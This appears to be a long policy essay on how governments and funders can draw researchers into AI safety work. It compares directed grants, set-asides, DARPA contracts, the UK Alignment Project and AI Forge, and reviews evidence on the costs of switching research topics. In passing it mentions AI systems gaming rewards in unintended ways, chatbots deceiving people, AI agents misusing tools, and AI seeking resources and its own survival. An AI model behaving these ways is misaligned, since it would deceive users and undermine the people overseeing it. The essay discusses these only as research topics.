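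*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examines 21 directed calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research held between 2011 and 2018. The calls covered natural science, engineering and medicine, and one was on software-intensive systems, which is closer to AI than anything in Myers's data. They drew 1,234 applications, of which 152 were funded.

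Mancuso and Broström measured how closely each researcher's papers matched the call, from five years before it to five years after. They compared applicants with similar Swedish researchers who could have applied but did not. Applicants moved towards the call by 12% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants. Surprisingly, rejected applicants moved almost as much as winners. The published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reports the same result.

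Writing the proposal may have led applicants to change topics. An applicant spends weeks reading about the topic and finding collaborators, and may carry on with a cheaper version of the project after a rejection. If so, directed calls are a bargain, because the Swedish foundation drew about eight applicants to the topic for each one it paid. Alternatively, the applicants may have already decided to change topics and applied because the call suited their plans, in which case the foundation paid for something that would have happened anyway.

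Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled whether applicants were already moving towards the topic before the call. Applicants' earlier papers showed no sign of such a shift, but this is only weak evidence against it, because researchers plan their work long before the papers appear.

Myers's evidence is stronger on whether money itself changes a winner's research direction, because it uses differences in institutes' budgets that were unrelated to the proposals. The Swedish winners and losers may have differed in ways that the matching missed. For instance, if reviewers preferred applicants with a long record on the topic, the winners had less room to move toward it. Even so, both studies suggest that we should expect only modest changes. The Swedish applicants moved by about an eighth of a standard deviation, with or without a grant.

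### Eleven projects on safe AI

These estimates can be compared with the budget for NSF's programme on safe AI, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million towards the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

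The call was stricter than its broad title suggested. Applicants had to state in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and explain how they would check. The NSF returned a proposal unread if it lacked a labelled section on each of these points. It also ruled out work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, and research on defending systems against attackers. The call gave interpretability a minor place, as something safety may require "in some instances".

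An engineer could still have relabeled old work to fit, but would have had to add a definition of safety and a test of it. The larger projects also had to include an experiment on a real system.

The NSF's first 11 awards totaled $10.9 million, an average of $0.99 million each. Six went to joint projects between two or three universities, so the money was split into 18 parts averaging about $0.6 million, or $150,000 to $200,000 a year over three or four years.

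The table sets the average award beside Myers's $4 million. The chances of winning are invented, for illustration.

| Chance of winning | Expected value of a $0.99 million award | Share of $4 million | Award needed to reach $4 million in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $0.99 million | 25% | $4 million |
| One in two | $0.50 million | 12% | $8 million |
| One in five | $0.20 million | 5% | $20 million |

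With a one-in-five chance of winning, a single award would have had to equal the programme's whole two-year budget. Whatever the applicants' odds, their expected awards cannot add up to more than the money available, so a round of $10.9 million could have given at most two teams an expected award of $4 million. To do the same for 100 researchers, a government would need $400 million.

The programme could still have succeeded without changing the average computer scientist's topic, because the NSF needed only 11 good teams. The NIH's calls also attracted applicants with $2–3 million. But the researchers who respond to a small sum are usually those whose work is already closest to the new topic. If Myers's results apply even roughly here, the NSF mostly paid for small changes of topic. The many robotics and control projects among the winners are consistent with this.

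Even a small change of topic can be valuable. A control engineer who has spent ten years proving that aircraft stay stable needs to change relatively little to attempt the same proof for a learned controller, and few people trained in machine learning could do it. A government can get such proofs fairly cheaply, but $1 million is unlikely to be enough to get the same engineer to study why chatbots deceive people.

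With so little money per applicant, the programme could have had a wide effect on the field only through what the director called its "clear message", which also reached people who never applied. But that message was short-lived, as the two deadlines were less than eight months apart and the NSF has since archived the programme. Archiving does not necessarily mean that the agency lost interest, because the call never offered a third deadline. Still, the programme closed to applications before students who began a doctorate in the autumn of 2023 had finished their first year.

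The longest projects from the first round should end around 2027. If their leaders behave like Myers's biomedical scientists, their papers will begin to move away from safety soon afterwards.

### Whether computer scientists are cheaper to move

There appears to be no estimate like Myers's for computer science. Switching topics would have to cost about one-twentieth of what it does in biomedicine for a one-in-five chance at the NSF's average award to persuade a researcher to make a 30% change in topic.

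Moving into some kinds of AI safety research is surely cheaper than changing topics in biology. A single piece of equipment in a biology laboratory routinely costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may have to replace several. About two-fifths of the applications to directed calls in Myers's data involved animals, which take time to breed and need approvals. A computer scientist can download a language model and the code for testing it in an afternoon, then drop the project within a month if it isn't working. Someone who trains robots by reward and punishment also already knows much of what is needed to study how AI systems earn rewards in unintended ways.

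But equipment can't account for most of the $4 million. Even ten instruments at $100,000 each would come to only $1 million. The rest must be largely skill and reputation, which computer scientists also lose when they move, and changing field may itself carry a penalty. But knowledge in AI goes out of date quickly. A researcher whose methods will be obsolete in three years has to learn new ones anyway, and so gives up less by learning them in another area.

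Computing adds to the cost of changing topic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how research that relies heavily on AI shifts spending towards computing clusters, training and running models, specialist data, and fees for access to companies' systems. The added cost depends on the new topic. A theorist needs almost no computing power. Someone who audits a chatbot from outside pays for each question, which may be affordable. Interpretability work on a large model requires enough hardware to run the model and record what happens inside it, and a university group that has never done this work may have no such hardware.

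The same work recommends that funders treat computing as a shared facility, like a telescope. For a government that wants researchers to change topic, a shared cluster has two advantages over larger grants. It makes switching easier for everyone who might move, including those who would lose a grant competition, and nobody has to relabel their work to use it.

High salaries in industry make it more expensive to change a researcher's topic. The professors in Myers and Tham's study said they would spend more of a grant on salaries than on anything else, so the same award hires fewer people in a field where companies compete for them. A student who moves to safety may also give up future income. If companies pay more for experience in making models more capable than for experience in making them safe, the student loses the difference every year after graduating, and a university grant will rarely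 cover it. If companies compete for safety researchers as well, the student loses little or may even gain. A funder should therefore look at job advertisements before it sets the size of its awards.

The NSF could replace much of this guesswork with an estimate. It has run many directed calls in computing, offering different amounts of money, and it holds both the winning and losing proposals. Myers's method also needs the published papers of researchers who did not apply, but little else. The result would help designers of the next programme judge whether $1 million is enough to attract newcomers or would mainly subsidise researchers already working on related topics.

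## Ways of giving the money, and whom each attracts

A funder could give out the same $20 million as a permanent share of a larger budget, contracts for a few chosen teams, grants from an open competition, or a fund that agencies run with advice from companies. Each form has different requirements for applicants and so attracts different people. Governments have tried all four, on AI or on subjects that raise similar worries. But with one main example of each, it is hard to separate the effect of the form from the effects of everything else about the programme.

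### A fixed share for ethics

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, from 1990 to 2003, to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In the United States, the NIH and the Department of Energy paid for it. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and led the NIH's side, announced at a press conference in 1988 that part of the money would go to studying the project's effects on society. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications, usually called ELSI, began in 1990. The NIH spent about 3% of its genome budget on it at first and later 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy set aside about 3%.

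With a set-aside, research on a topic doesn't have to compete for money with the science it accompanies. The NIH's genome budget grew several times over during the project and the ethics money grew with it, so nobody had to argue each year that a study of insurance law deserved funding more than a sequencing machine. Applicants still competed with one another under ordinary peer review. The NIH named broad areas, such as privacy, consent and the introduction of genetic tests, and largely left the choice of question to applicants.

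The ethics money drew lawyers, philosophers, sociologists, historians, doctors and genetic counsellors. Most of them had little to give up. A philosopher who took up genetics, for example, had to learn some biology but could go on doing philosophy. The fixed share also made future funding easy to predict, which matters to a student choosing a thesis topic. People joked that the project was a full-employment act for bioethicists. From 2004 the NIH also paid for dedicated research centres, and by then some scholars had spent most of their careers on the subject. Geneticists had no reason to change their work, because the ethics money went to other people.

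Early grants paid for coordinated pilot studies on how to offer a test for carriers of the cystic fibrosis gene, before such testing became routine. Other grantees studied whether insurers and employers would use genetic information against people. Congress banned much of this in 2008, eighteen years after the programme began. It is hard to say how much the research contributed to the law, because patients' groups and leading genome scientists had also lobbied for it.

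Early critics complained that the programme had little influence on policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the programme had no way of turning its findings into policy, and recommended an independent advisory body. The two agencies' joint working group on ethics had no authority. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the group in the mid-1990s, wrote in *The Clone Age* (1999) that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done.

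The programme had little influence on the science either. In *Lessons Learned from the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Program* (2005), Erik Fisher looked for lessons that a new nanotechnology programme could use, and argued that the earlier programme was not designed to influence the research it accompanied. Its ethicists studied what might happen once the scientists, who decided how to read the genome, were able to read it.

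Eric Juengst, who first ran the NIH's programme, defended its design on the grounds that grants leave scholars free to reach conclusions their funder dislikes, which a government commission may not. In a 2014 review of the programme's first two decades, McEwen and colleagues argued that its studies had significantly affected medicine, public policy and how scientists conduct genomic research. Several of them worked for the institute that ran the programme, so they were not neutral. But they had a point about research practice, since anyone who collects DNA today has to deal with the questions about consent and data sharing that ELSI researchers worked on for years.

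A government could easily copy the arrangement for AI. In the United States, 5% of federal spending on AI research would be about $165 million a year, roughly sixteen times what the NSF planned to spend each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The wording would affect whom the money attracted. A share reserved for "accountability" would probably bring in lawyers and social scientists, as in genomics, whereas a share reserved for interpretability would go mostly to people who already work in machine learning.

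Control over the science would be even weaker than it was in genomics. The NIH and the Department of Energy paid for the American part of the genome project and could have given ethicists a say in it. Companies build the most capable AI systems with their own money, so a share of the public research budget gives nobody a say in how they do it. An agency with a quota to fill also has a motive to accept relabelled work.

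### Contracted teams at DARPA

DARPA, the US defence research agency, controls the research it funds much more closely. A programme manager defines a problem, hires teams to work on it and has them all tested in a similar way. The manager can redirect or drop a team that falls behind.

David Gunning managed DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which aimed to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Would-be applicants heard the plan at a briefing in August 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) divided the work into explainable models, the interface that presents an explanation to the user, and the psychology of what people accept as an explanation. DARPA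 also chose two kinds of test problem in advance, one in data analysis and the other in autonomous systems.

Some months into the work, Gunning (2017) stated the aim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* as a list of users' questions: why a system did one thing and not another, when they can trust it, and how to correct an error. This is a much narrower endorsement than "transparency", and it showed the teams that DARPA would judge an explanation by its effect on a user.

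DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems. Universities such as Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon led most of them, and companies or research institutes led the rest. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these teams were responsible for the models and the interfaces. A separate team worked on the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory organised the evaluation.

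A contract like this suits groups that can start at once. Somebody who needs two years to learn the subject would miss half the programme, so the money went mainly to established AI laboratories. The main outsiders were psychologists, who were involved because DARPA had made psychology a separate part of the job.

The teams produced a range of new methods, a shared software toolkit and many experiments on users. People generally preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and a complicated explanation could hinder them. These results are probably more useful than another method, because many researchers had assumed that explanations help. Testing on users spread slowly, however. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of explainability papers from leading AI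 conferences, found that only about one in five evaluated its method with users.

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticised the whole approach of explaining opaque models and argued for models that people can understand from the start. The criticism applies more to the field as a whole than to DARPA, whose plan already included such models as one of three strategies. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists these as changing deep learning so that it produces explanations, using interpretable models, and inferring a readable model from the behaviour of an opaque one.

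Explanations can also reveal information about a system or the data used to train it, a risk that few people had considered. A programme meant to increase trust therefore helped open up a branch of security research, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers are still discovering new attacks that extract such information.

### Did DARPA make the field grow?

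Explainability research grew quickly during these years, and DARPA often gets some of the credit. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but a steadily rising number from 2016 on. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers from all fields. Outside computer science, growth was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

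European data protection law changed in the same period. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain rights when a computer makes decisions about them. Many AI researchers took these rights to include a right to an explanation, although lawyers dispute whether they do.

| Year | DARPA's programme | European law | Explainability papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DARPA plans the programme | GDPR under negotiation | Three in the conference review |
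| 2016 | Briefing for applicants in August | EU adopts the GDPR in April | Steady rise begins; fast growth outside computer science |
| 2017 | Research begins | | Rise continues |
| 2018 | Research under way | GDPR takes effect in May | Fast growth outside computer science |
| 2021 | Research ends | European Commission proposes a law on AI | Fast growth outside computer science |

DARPA joined a field that had already begun to grow. Its money cannot have caused the rise in 2016, because the funded research had not begun, and even the briefing in August came too late for most papers published that year. Several of the computer science papers that explainability researchers cite most often are older than the programme. The most cited one in Jacovi's collection, *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, came out in 2016 and introduced a way to explain the predictions of any classifier, a system that sorts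 things into categories.

The law fits the dates somewhat better, because the growth outside computer science coincides with its adoption and entry into force. Researchers did notice the law, since an article on the European "right to explanation" is among the works that explainability papers in mathematics cite most, by Jacovi's count. But the dates still don't fit exactly, because most papers published in 2016 were probably under way before the EU adopted the law. Jacovi does not attribute the growth to any cause.

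A third candidate is deep learning itself, which spread quickly after 2012. Its opacity would have led some researchers to work on explanations without government help. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) says that deep learning created the need, DARPA's programme was the first sign of interest, and European law then turned researchers towards interpretable models. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of research on robots and similar systems, credits the GDPR and general pressure for explanations. Both give their accounts in a few sentences of background, so they are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what happened.

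DARPA has the strongest claim to having popularised the name "XAI". The abbreviation had existed since 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy* reports one view that it caught on only after DARPA published its work. The change of name makes the growth harder to measure. Jacovi searched for papers partly by terms such as "XAI" and "explainability", and warns that this vocabulary is much newer than the research. Some apparent newcomers may therefore have worked in the field for years under another name.

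Two comparisons could partly separate these causes. Comparing the teams that DARPA chose with those that applied and lost would test the effect of the contracts. Comparing American with European authors around 2018 would give only weak evidence of the law's effect, since American researchers read European law too. Until somebody makes such comparisons, the evidence supports at most the claim that DARPA gave a growing field its name, some money and a body of experiments on users.

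### An open call across disciplines

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million from an international coalition of governments, charities and companies.

Anyone with a suitable proposal could apply, from any country. The project published a research agenda that describes open problems by discipline. An economist could look up the questions on economics and game theory, and a complexity theorist those on computational complexity, without first reading ten years of writing on AI safety. The agenda reduces the work of switching fields, which a larger grant does not do.

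UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application on criteria including relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants, which is 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications.

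The response was rather surprising given the odds. Grants ranged from about £50,000 to £1 million, so for an applicant with average odds, even the largest had an expected value of only about £75,000, a tiny fraction of Myers's $4 million for biomedicine. Either computer scientists and mathematicians need much less money to change their research, or most applicants did not have to change theirs much. The second explanation seems likelier, because the agenda invited people to use the methods they already had. An initial application may also have taken only a few days.

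The winners come from mathematics, learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn), economics and cognitive science, among other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They will study, among other things, what a system should remember and forget about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can reach many possible solutions, and it is hard to predict which. Silverstein and a colleague have designed an optimiser that follows a known probability distribution, and the new project will test whether this makes training easier to steer.

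Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. It was already working on safety, so it is not a newcomer. UK AISI chose these three projects to illustrate the range of the whole group, so we can't tell from them what share of the 60 were newcomers. An analyst could find out by checking the winners' earlier publications.

In the Swedish directed calls that Mancuso and Broström studied, rejected applicants moved towards the topic almost as much as winners did. If that happened here, the project turned more than 700 rejected teams slightly towards alignment at almost no cost. But the Swedish effect may have come from the weeks applicants spent writing a proposal, and here only the 101 on the shortlist had to write a full one. A two-stage competition saves applicants a great deal of wasted work, but it may also lose some of this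 benefit.

Broad funding also carries a risk that a mathematician who wins an alignment grant will prove a theorem that interests other mathematicians but has no use in any AI system. UK AISI assessed the applications for "actionability", and its staff worked with shortlisted applicants on how their results would help. Whether this was enough will not be clear for some years.

Companies that build AI also pay for part of the programme. When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, new partners brought the total funding for alignment research to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Microsoft joined at the same time, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were already members. Abdalla and Abdalla's worry about industry money in universities applies here, because researchers who hope for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass a sponsor. The usual safeguard is to keep sponsors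 out of the selection, which UK AISI says is done by reviewers and the board. Pooling the money also helps, because no single company pays for most of it.

The £27 million covers more than the first 60 grants. UK AISI planned to open applications for a second round in the summer of 2026, when the first-round projects had produced few results. It therefore had to design the second call based on the applications it had received, without knowing whether economists and physicists would be good at alignment research.

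### A forum that keeps changing its questions

The United States chose a more closed arrangement for its latest programme, AI Forge. Through it, DARPA and the NSF are carrying out the 2025 Action Plan's proposal for a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Universities will lead the research. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that launched the programme, argues that companies neglect national security problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. The report is also unusually open about the purpose of an endorsement, saying that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community".

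The questions came from a January 2026 workshop of eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, not from universities. The organisers turned the results into fifteen research challenges, five for each topic, and they revise the list every six months.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice of 1 June, then asked universities whether they were interested in the programme. It gave them three weeks to respond and allowed one reply per university, approved by senior management. It asked about past research, but also about links with the defence industry and whether the university had ever signed a subcontract on government terms within 30 days of being selected. DARPA took the nearly 130 replies as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". That overstates the evidence, because replies weren't binding and a university that didn't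 reply risked missing the money.

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the competition, and a Governing Council makes the decisions. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website where universities submit their ideas, describes the steps. A team sends a five-page abstract on one challenge. The council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and after twelve months the team demonstrates its results to the council.

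DARPA's notice described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. In the first cycle the maximum was $1.5 million, including overheads. Teams also get computing power and access to the companies' models. A team awarded that maximum would have about five times as much to spend per year as the average winner of the NSF's competition on safe AI. For some experiments on the largest models, access may be worth more than the money, since few universities could run them otherwise.

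The one-year limit probably keeps newcomers out. A professor who needs a year to learn interpretability would have no funded time left to use it, and no doctoral student can complete a thesis in that time. The award suits a laboratory that already has the staff and skills and wants to speed up its work.

The eligibility rules narrow the field further. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, and if several arrive, only the first valid one counts. A university therefore has reason to hold its own competition first, which a well-known professor is more likely to win than a lecturer new to the subject. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and other foreign researchers need prior approval to take part in the pitch. American computer science depends heavily on students and staff from abroad, so these restrictions exclude many of the younger people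 an endorsement is supposed to attract. Britain's project, by contrast, took applications from 42 countries.

Frequent revision is attractive in a field where a question can become obsolete within a year, but it makes the programme hard to follow. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the second cycle has nine challenges instead of fifteen, and a fourth topic, AI assurance. Checking scientific results produced by AI, which came under interpretability in June, now comes under assurance. Teams that lose may apply again, but only if their idea fits the new list. Because each list lasts six months, researchers learn little from it about whether a topic will still attract money in three years, so the programme sends only a weak signal to students.

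Another objection is that the public is subsidising the companies if they helped choose problems they would have worked on anyway. DARPA promises them that they can "leverage the brainpower" of top university researchers, and some of the companies that build the most advanced models already pay for interpretability and robustness research themselves. DARPA answers that the challenges concern early research and military needs that the market ignores, and that teams should normally release their results under open-source licences for everyone to use. The list of challenges partly supports the first point. Few commercial customers need to keep an AI agent from leaking information between levels of military secrecy, but stopping agents from misusing their tools matters to every company that sells them.

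It is too early to judge the results. GovSignals says the first cycle has closed, but its undated page about the programme still listed 129 participating universities, no active projects and no published outcomes. The budget is unclear. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a department release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives a figure of $40 million but not the period it covers. At $1.5 million each, that would pay for at most 26 projects, or about one for every five participating universities. AI Forge may help American laboratories solve particular problems for the armed forces. Steering "the broader AI community" would require many researchers who never receive an award to follow its list, and there is no evidence yet that they do.

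### Choosing a form

In these four cases, newcomers came mainly where they could use the skills they already had. The genome programme let lawyers work as lawyers, and the Alignment Project lets economists do economics. Both programmes gave up some control over the results by doing so. DARPA specified its problems much more closely and mostly attracted people who could already solve them, which is reasonable for a funder that needs a tool within four years.

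This pattern is only suggestive, because the grants differ in subject as well as form. A lawyer can work on ethics more easily than on adversarial robustness, whatever the form of the grant. Still, a ministry that wants more people in AI safety would do better to start with an open call and a published agenda, and add a set-aside if it can persuade the legislature to protect one. Contracts make more sense later, once there are enough capable teams to choose from.

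| Form | Speed | Entrants attracted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside (genome ethics programme) | About two years from announcement to first grants; results over decades | Many, mostly from law, philosophy and social science | Little hold on policy or on the science |
| Contracted teams (DARPA's explainable AI) | Two years to plan, four years of research | Few directly, apart from psychologists; wider effect uncertain | Favours established laboratories |
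| Open international call (Alignment Project) | First awards about a year or less after launch | Some mathematicians, economists and physicists; total share unknown | Results may have little use in real AI systems |
| Forum of agencies, universities and companies (AI Forge) | One-year projects; new challenges every six months | Probably few, because of the short projects and limits on who can lead | Too short and changeable to build a career on |

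## Bringing people into the field and keeping them there

Myers found that the work of researchers who won directed grants had drifted back from the funder's topic within four to five years. A government that wants a lasting field of AI safety research needs people who will build a career on the subject. Part of what makes switching hard for them is the risk that their new work will be worse than their old work.

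### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this risk in about 26 million papers. They listed the journals that each paper cited and compared them with the journals its author had cited before. The size of the change, or pivot, is

pivot = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* is a list of the shares of earlier citations that went to each journal, and *b* is the same list for the new paper. The result is 0 if the mix of journals is unchanged and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. Take a control engineer who has always cited one control journal and one robotics journal equally. A new paper that cites the control journal and a machine-learning journal equally scores 0.5, and one that cites only the machine-learning journal scores 1.

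About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the most-cited 5% of their field and year, compared with only about 2% of those furthest from it. This gap has grown over five decades and appears at every career stage and in nearly every field. The likely reason is that a scientist's expertise, reputation and contacts do not carry over to the new field, as *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

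Researchers often change topic because their old work is going badly, and that alone could make pivots look harmful. The pandemic offered a way to check this because it drew in many scientists whose work was going well. COVID-19 papers were cited more than other papers, but among them, those by scientists whose earlier work was further from the subject still did worse. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* raises the related worry that many of these authors may have lacked the background for the subject. The pandemic was a stronger signal than any minister could send, and it made the topic more rewarding for everyone who took it up, but it did not make newcomers as good at it as people who had studied viruses for years.

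Citations are an imperfect measure of whether research gives a government what it wants. A paper that settles a question about AI safety may have few readers, and therefore few citations, because the field is small. But hiring committees look at citations, so having few of them can hurt a researcher's career even when the work is useful.

An AI researcher who switches from making language models more capable to making them interpretable will cite many of the same conferences, so would barely register as having moved. The economists and physicists in Britain's Alignment Project have moved much further. If the penalty applies to them, their first papers on alignment will probably disappoint, and a funder who judges them on those papers will give up too soon.

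### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Newcomers may also stay away because of the people already in a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists who were still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

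After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, fully offsetting the loss within five years. The growth came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few were new to research. They worked on the subfield's main questions, but cited more recent work and drew on ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

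Only three of the 452 dead scientists had recently sat on an NIH review panel, and only three had edited a journal, so few could have used those positions to keep rivals out. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own subfield. Entry rose by about 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more-cited scientists, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% in the others.

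Former collaborators may do more of the gatekeeping. Outsiders' papers increased by about 14% where few or none of these collaborators had served on NIH panels, but did not detectably increase where more had. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, since subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

In light of this, a funder of AI safety research could keep a small circle of established safety researchers from dominating its review panels, though in a young field there may be few other people who can judge the proposals. It could also avoid building the programme around one famous laboratory. This is compatible with the evidence that topics grew after a star won a prize, because they grew most when the winner had taken up the topic recently. A topic that a star has just entered seems to have room for others, whereas one that a star has led for twenty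 years may seem to have little.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI safety is one. Few professors have dominated it for decades, but its community is close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes it as concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, with many members connected by friendship and shared funders. Some publish mainly on their own web forums. Outsiders may find such a community as discouraging as a famous rival. Academics who study language processing have complained that young interpretability researchers ignore the established conferences and rediscover existing methods.

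### Professors, new faculty or doctoral students

Established professors can start soonest and already have laboratories, but they lose the most by switching topics. At Myers's figure of roughly $4 million for a 30% change of topic, a ministry could afford to recruit very few of them.

Doctoral applicants face a much smaller penalty for changing subject. Xiang and colleagues examined all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect.

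Students who were admitted after changing subject took longer to finish. At any given time, they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as many papers as other students, and those papers were cited about as often, so the citation penalty that Hill and colleagues found does not appear in this group. They were also no more likely to produce an outstanding success.

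These figures measure the distance between a degree and a doctoral programme, not between research topics. By this measure, a computer science graduate who joins a computer science department to work on AI safety has not changed subject. The costs would fall on a mathematician or philosopher who needs to enter a computer science department to do the work. A funder could reduce them by giving such students fellowships long enough to cover the extra year.

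It could also pay for research placements before they apply. Applicants who had been through an undergraduate research programme were 8 percentage points more likely to win admission, ten times the average penalty for changing subject. Much of that difference may reflect the kind of student who gets a placement. But a placement in the new field can also provide a reference from someone who works in it, and there are signs that such a reference removes about three-quarters of the penalty. (The estimate is uncertain, and was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance.)

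It is harder to establish whether early training fixes the direction of a career. The best evidence comes from the Vietnam War, when young American doctors could meet their obligation to serve by training in research at the NIH. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) compared participants with applicants who had passed the first screening but were not selected. Participants were twice as likely to take a research job afterwards. They also kept a recognisable style of research that linked laboratory science to the treatment of patients for the rest of their careers.

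Many of those doctors presumably applied to avoid the war, which supports the idea that people can come to care about a subject after they start working on it. The selected applicants may still have been more promising in ways the records do not show. The programme also gave them much more than a stipend, because they spent two or three years in one of the best research institutions in the world.

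Fellowships also let a funder influence which topics students work on. Most doctoral students in American laboratories are paid from a professor's grant and work on whatever the grant is for. A fellowship belongs to the student, who can take it to a different supervisor. A ministry that wants more research on interpretability can therefore offer fellowships for that subject and let students look for professors willing to supervise it. This gives professors a reason to become interested, since they gain a student at little cost to their own grants.

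New faculty members choose the topic on which they will build a laboratory, then train students in it for decades. A first grant seems to matter a lot at this stage. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose applications had scored just above and just below the line for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much research funding, partly because those just below it applied for less funding. The result shows that an early grant helps people stay in research, but not that it keeps them on the same topic.

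New faculty are also under pressure to publish before they come up for tenure (a permanent post), so this is a bad time for them to try work that lowers their citations. Influencing whom a university hires is probably easier than persuading someone already hired to change research topic. A government could pay a new AI safety professor's salary for the first five years on condition that the university keeps the post afterwards.

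By a rough estimate, money goes further on students than on redirecting professors. If a doctoral place costs $100,000 a year for five years, the $4 million that might move one biomedical professor by 30% would pay for eight doctorates. But students need supervisors, and a ministry that starts with hundreds of fellowships and no new professors will leave many students without one. It makes sense to fund a few faculty posts first and add fellowships as the number of posts grows.

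### What AI researchers think of safety

Lack of sympathy for AI safety is no longer the main obstacle to bringing researchers into the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that 47% of the machine-learning researchers who answered its 2016 survey thought society should give AI safety research more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68%, although it defined safety differently, which may explain some of the rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found 70% among 1,329 respondents in 2023, about the same as the year before. Most of the rise therefore came before the Bletchley Declaration.

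Researchers can want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves or sharing the public's reasons for wanting it. In the same 2023 survey, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. An official statement that repeats the most alarming predictions may therefore put off some of the people it is meant to attract.

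Many AI researchers also know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek things like resources and their own survival. In informal interviews, some AI researchers have said they feel unqualified to work on safety, or that there is too little literature to start from. A published agenda or a summer school could help at little cost.

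Uncertainty about what to work on is another obstacle. *Expert Survey* (2025), in which specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, lists this uncertainty as a bottleneck alongside a shortage of skilled people. Without guidance, newcomers may copy whatever the most visible laboratories are doing.

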